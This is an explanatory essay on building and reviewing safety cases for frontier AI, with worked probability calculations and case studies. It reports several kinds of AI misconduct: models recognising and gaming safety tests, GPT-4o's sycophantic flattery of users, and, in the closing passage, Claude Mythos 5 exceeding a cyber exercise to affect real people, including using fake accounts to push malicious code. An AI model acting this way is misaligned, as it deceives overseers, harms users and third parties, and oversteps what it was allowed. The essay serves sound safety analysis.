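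As the researchers worked through the argument, they withdrew the justification for oversight that they had inherited. They also challenged a claim about taking the agent out of service, partly because its code might already be in robots that customers had bought, and switching off the agent would not fix those robots. They concluded that the exercise had changed the argument, the proposed decision and the system itself. The test covered only one fictional company, and the people who ran it had helped to develop the method, but a safety case is useful if it leads engineers to change the product.

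### When the decision comes first

The biggest danger is that a company decides to release a system and then writes a safety case to justify the decision. This happened, in effect, with the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft flown by Britain's Royal Air Force. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and it exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

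The Nimrod was declared safe in a safety case prepared in 2004 and 2005. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Under the rule in Assurance 2.0, that many unresolved hazards would have left the top claim unsupported.

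*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how little scrutiny the Nimrod aircraft's safety case received. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. It did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where the fire later started, although fuel and very hot pipes were close together there.

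The Nimrod's 30-year safety record was real evidence, but about a younger aircraft, and people had come to regard its repeated fuel leaks as normal. AI developers could make a similar mistake by relying on the good behaviour of earlier models, because a new model may have abilities that the earlier ones lacked.

Haddon-Cave recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep safety cases but change how it prepared them:

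- Call them "Risk Cases", because their purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety.
- Have the armed forces and their regulator write and maintain them, instead of paying industry to do it.
- Give front-line operators and maintainers a major role.
- Keep each case short and easy to understand, and concentrate on the most serious risks.
- Maintain one case throughout the aircraft's life, backed by a single register of risks.

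In December 2009, Haddon-Cave (2009, *Nimrod Review*) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The review had proposed renaming them "risk cases", but Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry later reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

Haddon-Cave's advice to bring safety cases in-house needs care when applied to AI. He wanted the aircraft's operators and regulators to take the work back from its manufacturer. An AI developer is often both manufacturer and operator, so a case written in-house would still come from the party that wants to sell the product. The developer's engineers have to contribute because they know the system best, but someone else has to challenge what they write.

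The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised the "epistemic effects" of safety cases, meaning how they affect people's reasoning, and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. Both could be right, depending on when the company starts writing. Drafting the claims early can help a company find out which tests it needs, but if it starts the week before launch, it can only arrange the results it already has.

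Outsiders can look for signs that the company made its decision before it made the safety case. The company may have announced a launch date before it wrote the top claim, or narrowed the claim after a bad result. The list of defeaters may contain only ones that were easy to refute. Outsiders can also ask what the company changed because of the case. If it changed nothing, either the system was unusually good from the start or nobody looked very hard for problems.

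### What an outside reviewer needs

A reviewer of a safety case needs independence, access to the raw results and the power to demand more tests. METR's work with Anthropic shows how much a reviewer can find with only some of these. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* rates the main claims in Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6 separately:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
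|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| The risk would still be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

METR accepted Anthropic's claim about the model's abilities and its conclusion about catastrophe, but was uncertain whether the claim supported the conclusion. It gave two undercutting defeaters. First, Anthropic had studied AI research as an early indicator for other fields but had not argued that dangerous automation would appear in AI research first. Second, AI might greatly speed up its own development without automating all of it. For example, progress could become dangerously fast if AI systems did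 all the engineering and experiments and people chose only the overall direction.

METR's other objections undermined the main evidence, the staff survey, which had only 16 respondents. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Even if all 16 people had chosen that answer, each could have thought the chance was 40%, so a unanimous result would not have shown that the risk was very low.

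Anthropic contacted the five people who had not initially chosen the lowest answer to clarify what they meant, then reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. One of the five was the person whose missing answer Anthropic had counted as negative. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Checking only the worrying answers is biased even when everybody is honest, because Anthropic would not have found anyone who had misread the question and given a reassuring answer by mistake.

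METR could find these problems because Anthropic gave it the survey questions and details of the follow-up. METR's independence was more limited, because Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything. METR was also free to say that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if it was never published. For its later report on four companies, METR obtained agreements that gave the companies no right to approve publication, although METR said that this pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

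METR also could not require Anthropic to provide better evidence. It said it would probably have requested much more information if evidence from outside the report had not reassured it. But Anthropic could have refused, whereas a vehicle authority can order a test and withhold approval until it sees the result.

An outsider without formal powers can affect a release by reporting in time. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. This schedule left enough time to fix missing refusals but not to run a laboratory trial with novices.

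### Testing whether decision-makers understand the case

A sound safety case is of limited use if the person who approves the release doesn't understand it. Barrett and colleagues say that people could once assume that whoever wrote a good safety case understood the system. They think this assumption is becoming less reliable because companies work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to write documents, and an AI-written document can be coherent even if nobody has thought it through.

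They propose that each decision-maker prepare a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case for the claim that they understand enough to decide. It covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why the company has framed the decision in that way. For each of these, the decision-maker has to demonstrate five abilities. In the water-utility case, an assessor might set these questions on the safety argument:

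| Ability | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Explain | Why does the company need a red-team exercise if the filter passed its test? |
| Reason | If the evaluation with novices is inconclusive, which subclaims still support the release? |
| Predict | What is likely to happen if the company removes the conversation cap? |
| Challenge | Which defeater is most likely to overturn the top claim? |
| Revise | A user has just published a new way around the filter. What should the company do? |

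Decision-makers also have to list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. They may rely on specialists for some details if they have good reason to trust them, since no chief executive can check every calculation. Barrett and colleagues designed tests of this kind but have not yet tried them on decision-makers, so nobody knows whether people who pass make better decisions. Executives could also memorize the answers, though an assessor could make that harder by asking how hypothetical new results would change the decision.

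### How often reviewers agree

Competent reviewers may still disagree about the same argument. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often experienced AI safety researchers agreed about which of two research proposals was better. Choosing between proposals differs from judging a safety case, but both require people to assess arguments about AI risk that no simple test can settle.

Four researchers scored each set of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Agreement was 53% before discussion. It rose to 68% afterwards among judgements made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues compared each person's scores with those of the pair they had not talked to, so the increase was not simply due to partners persuading each other. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had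 misread the proposal.

The final benchmark contains 92 comparisons, with estimated human agreement of 77%. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Experts would probably agree less often about closer cases, and a company most needs a second opinion when a safety case is borderline.

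AI models did worse. The best model in the August 2026 study, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Most models were not clearly better than chance. A company can reasonably use a model to look for missing evidence or suggest defeaters, because a person can check each suggestion. But these results give little reason to let a model decide whether the whole argument is good enough.

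Companies should also be wary of relying on one human reviewer. Several people could rate each subclaim separately before they discuss the case, and the company could keep the ratings from before and after the discussion. If the reviewers still disagree about B2 after clearing up any misreadings, the report to the decision-maker should include that disagreement as well as their joint conclusion.

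## Combining the evidence by calculation

Two reviewers can accept the same safety argument and still disagree about how much its evidence should reassure them. A calculation makes that judgement explicit, because the company has to put a number on the strength of each result and say which results could be wrong for the same reason.

### A worked example

This example and all its numbers are imaginary. A company starts with odds of 1 to 4 that its new model is unsafe, meaning that its risk is unacceptable. It will release the model only if the odds fall to 1 to 100 or lower, which is the right limit if a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay. It then gets four favourable results:

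| Evidence | Probability if unsafe | Probability if safe | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting view | – | – | – | 0.25 |
| Clean benchmark | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Two clean red-team campaigns | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.198 | 0.0247 |
| Interpretability check | – | – | 0.5 | 0.0123 |
| Limited-release data | – | – | 0.6 | 0.0074 |

An unsafe model has a 40% chance of surviving one red-team campaign and a safe model has a 90% chance, so their chances of surviving two independent campaigns are 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.9² = 0.81. The company estimated the ratios for the last two sources directly.

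Odds of 0.0074 are about 1 to 135, so the company releases the model. It needs all four results to do so, because leaving out any one would keep the odds above 0.01.

### The same example with a shared failure

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if an unsafe model that has passed the benchmark is no more likely than before to survive the red-teaming. Evaluation awareness would break this assumption. Suppose that, with probability *s*, an unsafe model recognises both behavioural tests and passes them, and that otherwise it passes at the old rates. Its chance of passing both is

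*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.45 × 0.16 = *s* + 0.072(1 − *s*).

A safe model still passes both with probability 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. If the other two sources stay as they were, the final odds are

0.25 × 0.5 × 0.6 × [*s* + 0.072(1 − *s*)] / 0.729.

| Chance that an unsafe model games both tests (*s*) | Likelihood ratio of both tests together | Final odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.099 | 0.0074 | Release |
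| 0.027 | 0.133 | 0.010 | Borderline |
| 0.1 | 0.226 | 0.017 | Do not release |
| 0.3 | 0.481 | 0.036 | Do not release |

The decision flips when *s* is about 0.027, or 1 in 37. Few companies could show that *s* is below that. By the rule of three, a company would need about 110 separately made unsafe models, none of which gamed the tests. Those models would also have to resemble one that became unsafe by accident.

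The company might respond by running more behavioural tests. If these were perfect, a safe model would always pass and an unsafe model would always fail unless it recognised them. A clean result would then have a likelihood ratio of *s*, because only unsafe models that game the tests would pass. The final odds could not fall below 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.6 × *s*, or 0.075*s*. At *s* = 0.3 this floor is 0.0225, more than twice the limit. If *s* is above 0.133, even perfect tests can't justify release. This floor is an example of the bottleneck that Kaur describes, in which one strategy governs all the model's responses.

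Realistic tests do worse than perfect ones. At *s* = 0.3, a third clean campaign would raise the odds slightly, from 0.0360 to 0.0366. A safe model fails one campaign in ten by chance, while a model that games tests never fails, so a long run of clean campaigns starts to suggest gaming. After ten additional clean campaigns, the odds would be about 0.089.

The company therefore needs evidence that a model can't fake by recognising a test. At *s* = 0.3, the interpretability check and the limited-release data would need a combined ratio of 0.083 instead of 0.3. The company could also try to reduce *s*, for example by repeating the tests with the model's signs of evaluation awareness suppressed. It should check whether the model can tell that the company is watching its first users closely. If so, the model could fake the limited-release data too, and the odds are higher than the formula gives.

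### Bayesian networks

The formula with *s* is a small Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and each arrow for a direct dependence. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. In the example, one node is whether the model is unsafe and another is whether it games tests, and both have arrows to the benchmark and the red-teaming. Missing arrows matter just as much, because leaving out an arrow from "games tests" to the limited-release data means assuming that the model behaves naturally with early users.

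When the company enters its results, software adds up the probabilities of all the hidden combinations that could have produced them and updates the hidden nodes. At *s* = 0.3, the clean results raise the chance that the model, if unsafe, games tests from 30% to 86%. An unsafe model would therefore probably pass another test of the same kind.

The tables grow quickly. A yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no nodes pointing to it needs 32 probabilities, and for a frontier model nobody has data for most of them. Experts have to guess the rest, and the software will produce a result even if their guesses are bad.

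Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an example about testing ordinary software. Their network includes the specification, the software and the test oracle, which decides whether each output is correct. They report that faulty software would pass its tests 33% of the time, but only 13% if somebody first confirmed that the specification was easy to test against. They say they made up the input probabilities. However, the inputs they print give about 14% and 8%, so the published results seem to contain a data-entry error. The extra check still helps with the corrected figures, but a reader could not spot the error from the outputs alone.

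### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, used a network to study safety arguments that combine two kinds of evidence for the claim that software fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. One is testing, in which the software runs thousands of times without a failure. The other is verification, in which engineers prove that the software meets its specification. The tests could mislead if the oracle that judges the test results is wrong, and the proof could mislead if the specification is wrong. Both can also fail together, because whoever builds the oracle may work from the same faulty specification.

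In a fairly ordinary case, testing alone left a 12% doubt about the claim, and so did verification alone. Combining them reduced the doubt to 4.5%. Treating the two as independent and multiplying the doubts would have given only 1.4%.

Other cases were stranger. In one, the assessor was 80% confident in the claim at the start:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification only | 96.6% |
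| 10,006 tests without a failure only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

Adding a successful proof to the successful tests multiplied the remaining doubt by almost 90. This assessor thought that perfect software was very rare and that imperfect software would almost never pass verification against a correct specification. Littlewood and Wright also assumed, pessimistically, that any software would pass against an incorrect specification. A successful proof therefore suggested that the specification was wrong, and it raised the assessor's probability of that from 0.04% to 3.7%. The assessor also thought a wrong specification almost always meant a wrong oracle, so the clean tests lost much of their value as evidence.

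Passing tests can lower confidence even when no proof is involved. In another case, 17,921 tests without a failure reduced confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because such a long run suggested that the oracle could not detect failures. For much the same reason, the additional red-team campaigns in the worked example raise the odds that the model is unsafe.

Littlewood and Wright don't say whether real experts hold beliefs that would produce these results, and some of the numbers look unrealistic. They noticed the effects because they worked out the formulas instead of only entering numbers into software, and they warn against naively trusting networks used in the usual way. A company can guard against surprises by adding its results one at a time and checking that it can explain the direction in which each one changes the odds.

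### Conservative Bayesian inference

The calculations so far all need a starting probability, and the answer can depend heavily on it. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the guesswork because assessors state only a few beliefs they can defend. They then use the starting probabilities that fit those beliefs and give the most pessimistic conclusion.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) applied a version of the method to self-driving cars. Earlier calculations of the mileage needed ignored what engineers knew before the road tests. That knowledge can help a great deal if the car's design gives strong reasons to expect it to be safe.

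An invented case shows how. Let *p* be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and suppose an assessor is 90% sure, from the design and simulations, that a car's rate is at most a tenth of that. The most pessimistic view consistent with this belief puts the 90% at exactly a tenth of *p*. It puts the other 10% just above *p*, where a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the car is no worse than human drivers are

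9 × e^(0.9*np*).

For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes about 76 million miles. With no starting belief, the rule of three requires 275 million. But an assessor who started only 50% sure would need about 300 million, more than with no starting belief. Most of the reduction in miles comes from the 90% starting belief, so the evidence for that belief needs at least as much scrutiny as the driving record.

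*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says the method could reduce testing to a feasible amount when confidence is already relatively high. However, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that naive attempts to be conservative can produce over-optimism. For example, the assessor above might try to be cautious by assigning the doubtful 10% to a death rate a hundred times the human one. But a car that bad would soon kill someone, so fewer than 700,000 miles without a death would be enough to reach 95% confidence. The cautious starting assumption is the death rate that is hardest to rule out by driving without a death.

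The same paper argues that a falling rate of disengagements, in which a human driver takes over, is not a suitable basis for safety claims. Drivers may take over less often because they have grown used to the car. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the approach to tests that may not be independent. They treat the chance that one failure follows another as a second unknown, alongside the overall failure rate.

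An AI company could treat evaluation awareness the same way. It could state the highest value of *s* that it can't rule out and calculate with that, instead of guessing that *s* is 0.3. In the worked example, a company that could defend an upper limit of 10% would get odds of 0.017 and would not release the model.

### Dempster–Shafer combination

An ordinary probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. A 50% chance that a model is safe could mean that strong evidence points both ways or that nobody has looked. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by letting people assign part of their belief to "don't know".

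For example, an interpretability team might assign 0.5 to "safe", 0.1 to "unsafe" and 0.4 to "either". Its belief that the model is safe is then 0.5, and the plausibility is 0.9, the sum of "safe" and "either". More evidence would normally narrow the gap between the two.

Dempster's rule combines evidence from two independent sources. It multiplies each assignment from one source by each assignment from the other and gives the product to whatever the two assignments have in common. It then discards the products of contradictory assignments and scales up the rest until they add to 1.

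Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist who discussed the rule in *A simple view of the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence* (1986), devised a famous counterexample to it. As *Zadeh Example* sets it out, two doctors examine one patient. Doctor A thinks the patient has meningitis, with probability 0.99, or a brain tumour, with probability 0.01. Doctor B thinks it is concussion, with probability 0.99, or a brain tumour, with probability 0.01. The products are:

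| | B: concussion (0.99) | B: tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| **A: meningitis (0.99)** | 0.9801, contradiction | 0.0099, contradiction |
| **A: tumour (0.01)** | 0.0099, contradiction | 0.0001, tumour |

The rule discards the three contradictions, which make up 99.99% of the total, and scales the remaining 0.0001 up to 1. The combined result is that the patient certainly has a brain tumour, although both doctors considered that very unlikely.

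A safety review could go wrong in the same way. Suppose one reviewer is 99% sure that a weak filter let a harmful answer through, and another is 99% sure that the model's training was to blame. Both allow a 1% chance that the test was faulty. Combining their judgments with Dempster's rule would give a 100% chance that the test was faulty, and the company might dismiss a real danger.

The problem arises partly because each doctor assigns zero probability to the diagnosis that the other prefers. If each instead gave that diagnosis 0.01 and reduced their own preferred diagnosis to 0.98, the combined probability of a tumour would be 0.5%. A company that uses the rule should therefore never let a source assign zero to something that is merely unlikely.

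Others have changed the rule or how they set up the problem. One later version of the theory skips the scaling and treats a large contradiction as a warning that the true answer may not be on the list. *Zadeh Example* obtains a realistic result by describing the problem as a small network of beliefs. Dezert, Tchamova and Han built an electronic circuit to reproduce the example and concluded that their results clearly invalidate Dempster's rule. One circuit can't settle how to combine experts' opinions. Because there are now many competing rules, a company should pick one before it sees its evidence.

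### Testing the methods themselves

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a review for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or something related, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway slightly changed the inventors' published worked examples and got absurd results for nine of the methods. The other three could not be tested this way, because two had no reproducible example and the third's example was unsuitable for altering.

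Many of the methods let strong evidence for some claims mask weak evidence for others. If confidence is 95% for each of 19 hazards and 5% for a twentieth, the simple average is still 90.5%, although the neglected hazard could be the one that kills people. Other methods give different results depending on how the writer divides the argument. The average of one claim at 95% and another at 50% is 72.5%, but if the writer splits the stronger claim into ten claims at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. One method barely responded to its inputs. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the completeness of a hazard list from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

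Graydon and Holloway also found very little evidence that any of the methods worked. Only two methods had any empirical support. For one, it was an experiment with 31 master's students, which the inventors used both to tune the method and to test it. For the other, it was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need further validation before anyone recommends using them to help justify putting a critical system into service.

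Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the absurd results come from relying too heavily on the numbers. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers calculate only after they have checked that the argument is logically sound and dealt with every defeater, so a claim with 5% confidence would already have stopped the review. They then use the calculation to find weak points, compare arguments and identify where more evidence would be worth gathering. Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood "fair chance" in different ways. They concede that numbers can do harm too, as when NASA's managers relied on risk estimates over their engineers' concerns before the Challenger disaster.

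This answers the extreme cases well but moderate cases less well. Reviewers might accept a claim as true while being only 70% sure of it, and averaging it with 19 stronger claims would hide their doubt unless somebody looked at the separate figures.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer use one formula for every argument. They choose the formula according to how the claims relate to one another, and the choice makes an enormous difference. They give an example with three claims, held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

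| Relation between the claims | Calculation | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and their doubts may be related in any way | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Product of the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the problem | Average | 85% |
| All address the same concerns, with complete overlap | Highest confidence | 90% |
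| Each supports the conclusion in a different way, with independent doubts | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The same three figures leave 45% doubt under one assumption and 0.3% under another. If a company reports 99.7% confidence, that number depends mostly on its belief that the three claims could not fail together.

Bloomfield and Rushby also show how confidence in an argument limits the claims that a company can make about risk. The overall risk is

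(confidence × risk if the argument is right) + (doubt × risk if the argument is wrong).

Suppose a company argues that the chance of a disaster is one in ten million, and is 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, the chance is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in 20,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. Improving the estimate of one in ten million would barely change the overall figure, but finding out whether the argument is right could reduce it greatly.

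### Attempts for frontier AI

Researchers have begun to try these methods on frontier AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied the two formulas that Assurance 2.0 used in early 2025, the product of confidences and the sum of doubts, to part of an argument that a model can't help much with cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but each needed about 99.3% confidence for overall confidence to reach 95%. The researchers thought this would be very hard to achieve for judgements about the future. A complete safety case would have many more components, though arguments with independent alternatives would need less confidence in each one.

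Part of that argument concerned withdrawing a dangerous AI function within a week. The company would have to detect a new kind of attack within a day, revise its safety case within five days and take the system offline within one more day. The researchers' estimates for these steps were 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying them gives 22%, while adding up the doubts gives more than 100%, which leaves no confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby later argued that 22% is the right answer, because each estimate assumes that the previous steps have succeeded. Even if 22% is wrong by ten or twenty points, the company can conclude from these estimates that its withdrawal plan probably won't work and that detection is the weakest step.

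The researchers got their estimates from language models acting as experts in a Delphi exercise, in which participants give their views separately and revise them after seeing each other's reasoning. Anyone can repeat such an exercise cheaply and read all the reasoning. But copies of one model, or models with similar training, may make the same mistakes, and their agreement would then be much weaker evidence than agreement among people with different backgrounds. The researchers found it hard to get credible numbers, though they thought that trying improved the safety case.

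They also distinguish between the probability inside a claim and confidence in the claim. A company could have little confidence in the claim that its model poses no cyber risk, but much more confidence in the claim that the chance of damage above a stated amount is at most 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting the probability inside the claim if the goal is to make a strong case for a particular number, because the argument then has to justify that number.

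In 2026, Kaur suggested using evidential ceilings to catch overconfident safety cases. A case would be unsound if it claimed more confidence than its sources could jointly support. Kaur doubts that the idea would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments. It does work in the invented example, where the other two sources have fixed ratios. A company that accepts *s* = 0.3 and still reports odds below 0.0225 has made a mistake, however many behavioural tests its model has passed.

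## Deciding when sources disagree

Combining results into one number can hide a disagreement between them. Suppose a red-team result multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by 10 and a set of evaluations divides them by 10. The odds end up where they started, yet the company has learned that either one of the results is misleading or the model is safe in some conditions and dangerous in others. Averaging can hide the same kind of conflict, since scores of 90 and 10 have the same mean as two scores of 50, even though only the first pair gives a reason to look further.

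A company could settle the matter by asking which source it trusts more, but if it wants to launch, it will tend to trust the one with good news. It does better to work through five questions in order, starting with the cheapest to answer:

1. Do the sources address the same claim, model version and conditions?
2. Could each source have detected the problem?
3. Do the sources that agree share a failure?
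4. What further test would separate the possible explanations?
5. If nobody can run that test in time, which restriction makes the decision safe under every remaining explanation?

### Working through the questions

Many conflicts disappear once it is clear that the sources tested different things. In the water-utility example, the clean benchmark result and the red team's successful attack can both be accurate, because the model may refuse single requests but comply over a long conversation. If the red team had tested last month's version, the company would also have to repeat the attack on the current one, because a later change might have removed the weakness or made it worse.

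A source that could not have detected a problem doesn't count against one that did. Single requests can't reveal a weakness to long conversations, so a clean result on the single-request benchmark has a likelihood ratio of 1 for that weakness. The company should also ask whether the red team could have reported a failure that wasn't there. Perhaps the judge mistook vague advice for usable instructions, which an engineer who runs water systems could probably check in an afternoon. Good results need the same scrutiny, or the company will correct only the mistakes that make its model look dangerous.

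The third question keeps people from simply counting the results on each side. Nine clean tests against one bad one are not a strong majority if the model could have passed all nine because it recognized that it was being tested.

To choose a further test, the company should write down what each explanation predicts. Suppose a new model misbehaves much less than its predecessor, either because its training has improved or because it recognises the tests. Another thousand runs of the same tests would be useless, since both explanations predict a thousand more good results. Now suppose the testers find a way to remove the signs of a test. The company expects misbehaviour in 1% of these runs if the training worked and in 10% if the model had been recognising tests. Fifty clean runs would divide the odds of the second explanation by

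(0.99 / 0.90)⁵⁰ ≈ 117.

If there is no time for such a test, the company needs a restriction that doesn't depend on the disputed fact. For example, if people disagree about whether a model's refusals hold up in long conversations, a cap on conversation length gives some protection either way. Instructing the model more firmly to refuse is a poor restriction because it relies on the refusals in dispute. If no restriction is tolerable under every remaining explanation of the disagreement, the company should delay deployment.

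### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, one of its ChatGPT models, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behavior. Its offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on those misgivings alone. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

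These sources were evidence for different claims. The evaluations covered areas such as mathematics, coding and general usefulness. The A/B tests measured whether people liked the model, while the testers judged whether it behaved as OpenAI intended. People often enjoy flattery, so a model can please its users and still be too sycophantic.

OpenAI also had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so the good scores were almost no evidence about it. The A/B result may even have been weak evidence of sycophancy. If a sycophantic update had an 80% chance of doing well in the A/B test and a sound update had a 60% chance (both figures are invented), doing well would multiply the odds of sycophancy by 1.33.

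One of the changes in training was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this reward probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B tests that gave good results also look at these ratings, so they were unlikely to show that training had pushed the model too far towards earning them.

OpenAI could have designed a test to separate the explanations fairly easily. It could have given the old and new versions the same prompts, in which a user states a false belief or a reckless plan, and counted how often each version agreed. Some of its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. During the test, OpenAI could have kept the old version as the default and offered the update to volunteers. Users would have lost little, because the old version was working.

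All this is easier to see in hindsight. The testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. A company that cancelled every update that felt slightly off might never release one, but OpenAI could have spent a few days investigating the testers' misgivings before deciding whether to release this one.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The response was quick, but even a few days exposed many people to the faulty version, because 500 million were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

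Afterwards, OpenAI made several changes to its process:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It planned to let volunteers try some updates before launch.
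- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's commitment to block launches on qualitative evidence is the most useful of these, since it would have applied in April. However, OpenAI did not specify how serious or widely shared testers' misgivings have to be to stop a launch. Without some rule, staff will have to argue about the next vague warning just before a launch, when they are least likely to give it a fair hearing.

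### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around the front of it while children were getting off. Someone filmed it, and the road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. NHTSA reasoned that because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, its cars had probably done this before.

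It was right. By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 illegal passes that school year, several of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo then filed a recall to correct the software in 3,067 vehicles, without taking them off the road. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, opened its own investigation.

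Waymo's published crash rates were well below those of human drivers, and the illegal passes of stopped school buses don't contradict them. A crash rate covers all driving, of which encounters with stopped school buses are a tiny part, and most illegal passes hurt nobody. If one pass in 10,000 injured a child, twenty passes would cause 0.002 injuries on average, so the crash record would almost certainly look the same with or without the fault. The second question applies here because the crash record could not have revealed the problem.

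Waymo's low crash rate is a reason to keep the service running, since human drivers would make many of the same trips and might injure more people. But the illegal passes of stopped school buses reveal a repeatable fault in a situation where the victim would probably be a child. Unlike one bad driver's mistake, this fault might affect any of Waymo's cars, because they share their software.

The EU's vehicle rules require acceptable risk both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario, so under them a low crash rate would not excuse the fault. A fair comparison for this scenario would need figures for how often Waymo cars and human drivers each met a stopped bus and how often they failed to stop. Human drivers break this law too, but that is no defence under the UN's standard of a competent and careful driver.

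The violations after the software update deserve particular weight because Waymo had identified a fault and believed it had a fix. Each later violation was evidence against the fix and, to some extent, against Waymo's methods for checking fixes. The claim that a fix works is about a new version of the software, so it needs its own tests.

The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were picking up and dropping off children, until the company could be sure that its cars would obey the law. Pausing at those times would have protected children whether or not the latest update worked, and the service could still have run for most of the day. Waymo kept operating. A pause would have lost it some trips, and human drivers would have made some of them instead, but the district had the better argument once an update had failed to stop the violations.

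### Claude Mythos 5.2

The disagreement over Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is harder to resolve, because one possible explanation is that the model knew about the tests.

In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of an earlier model, Mythos 5, in a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

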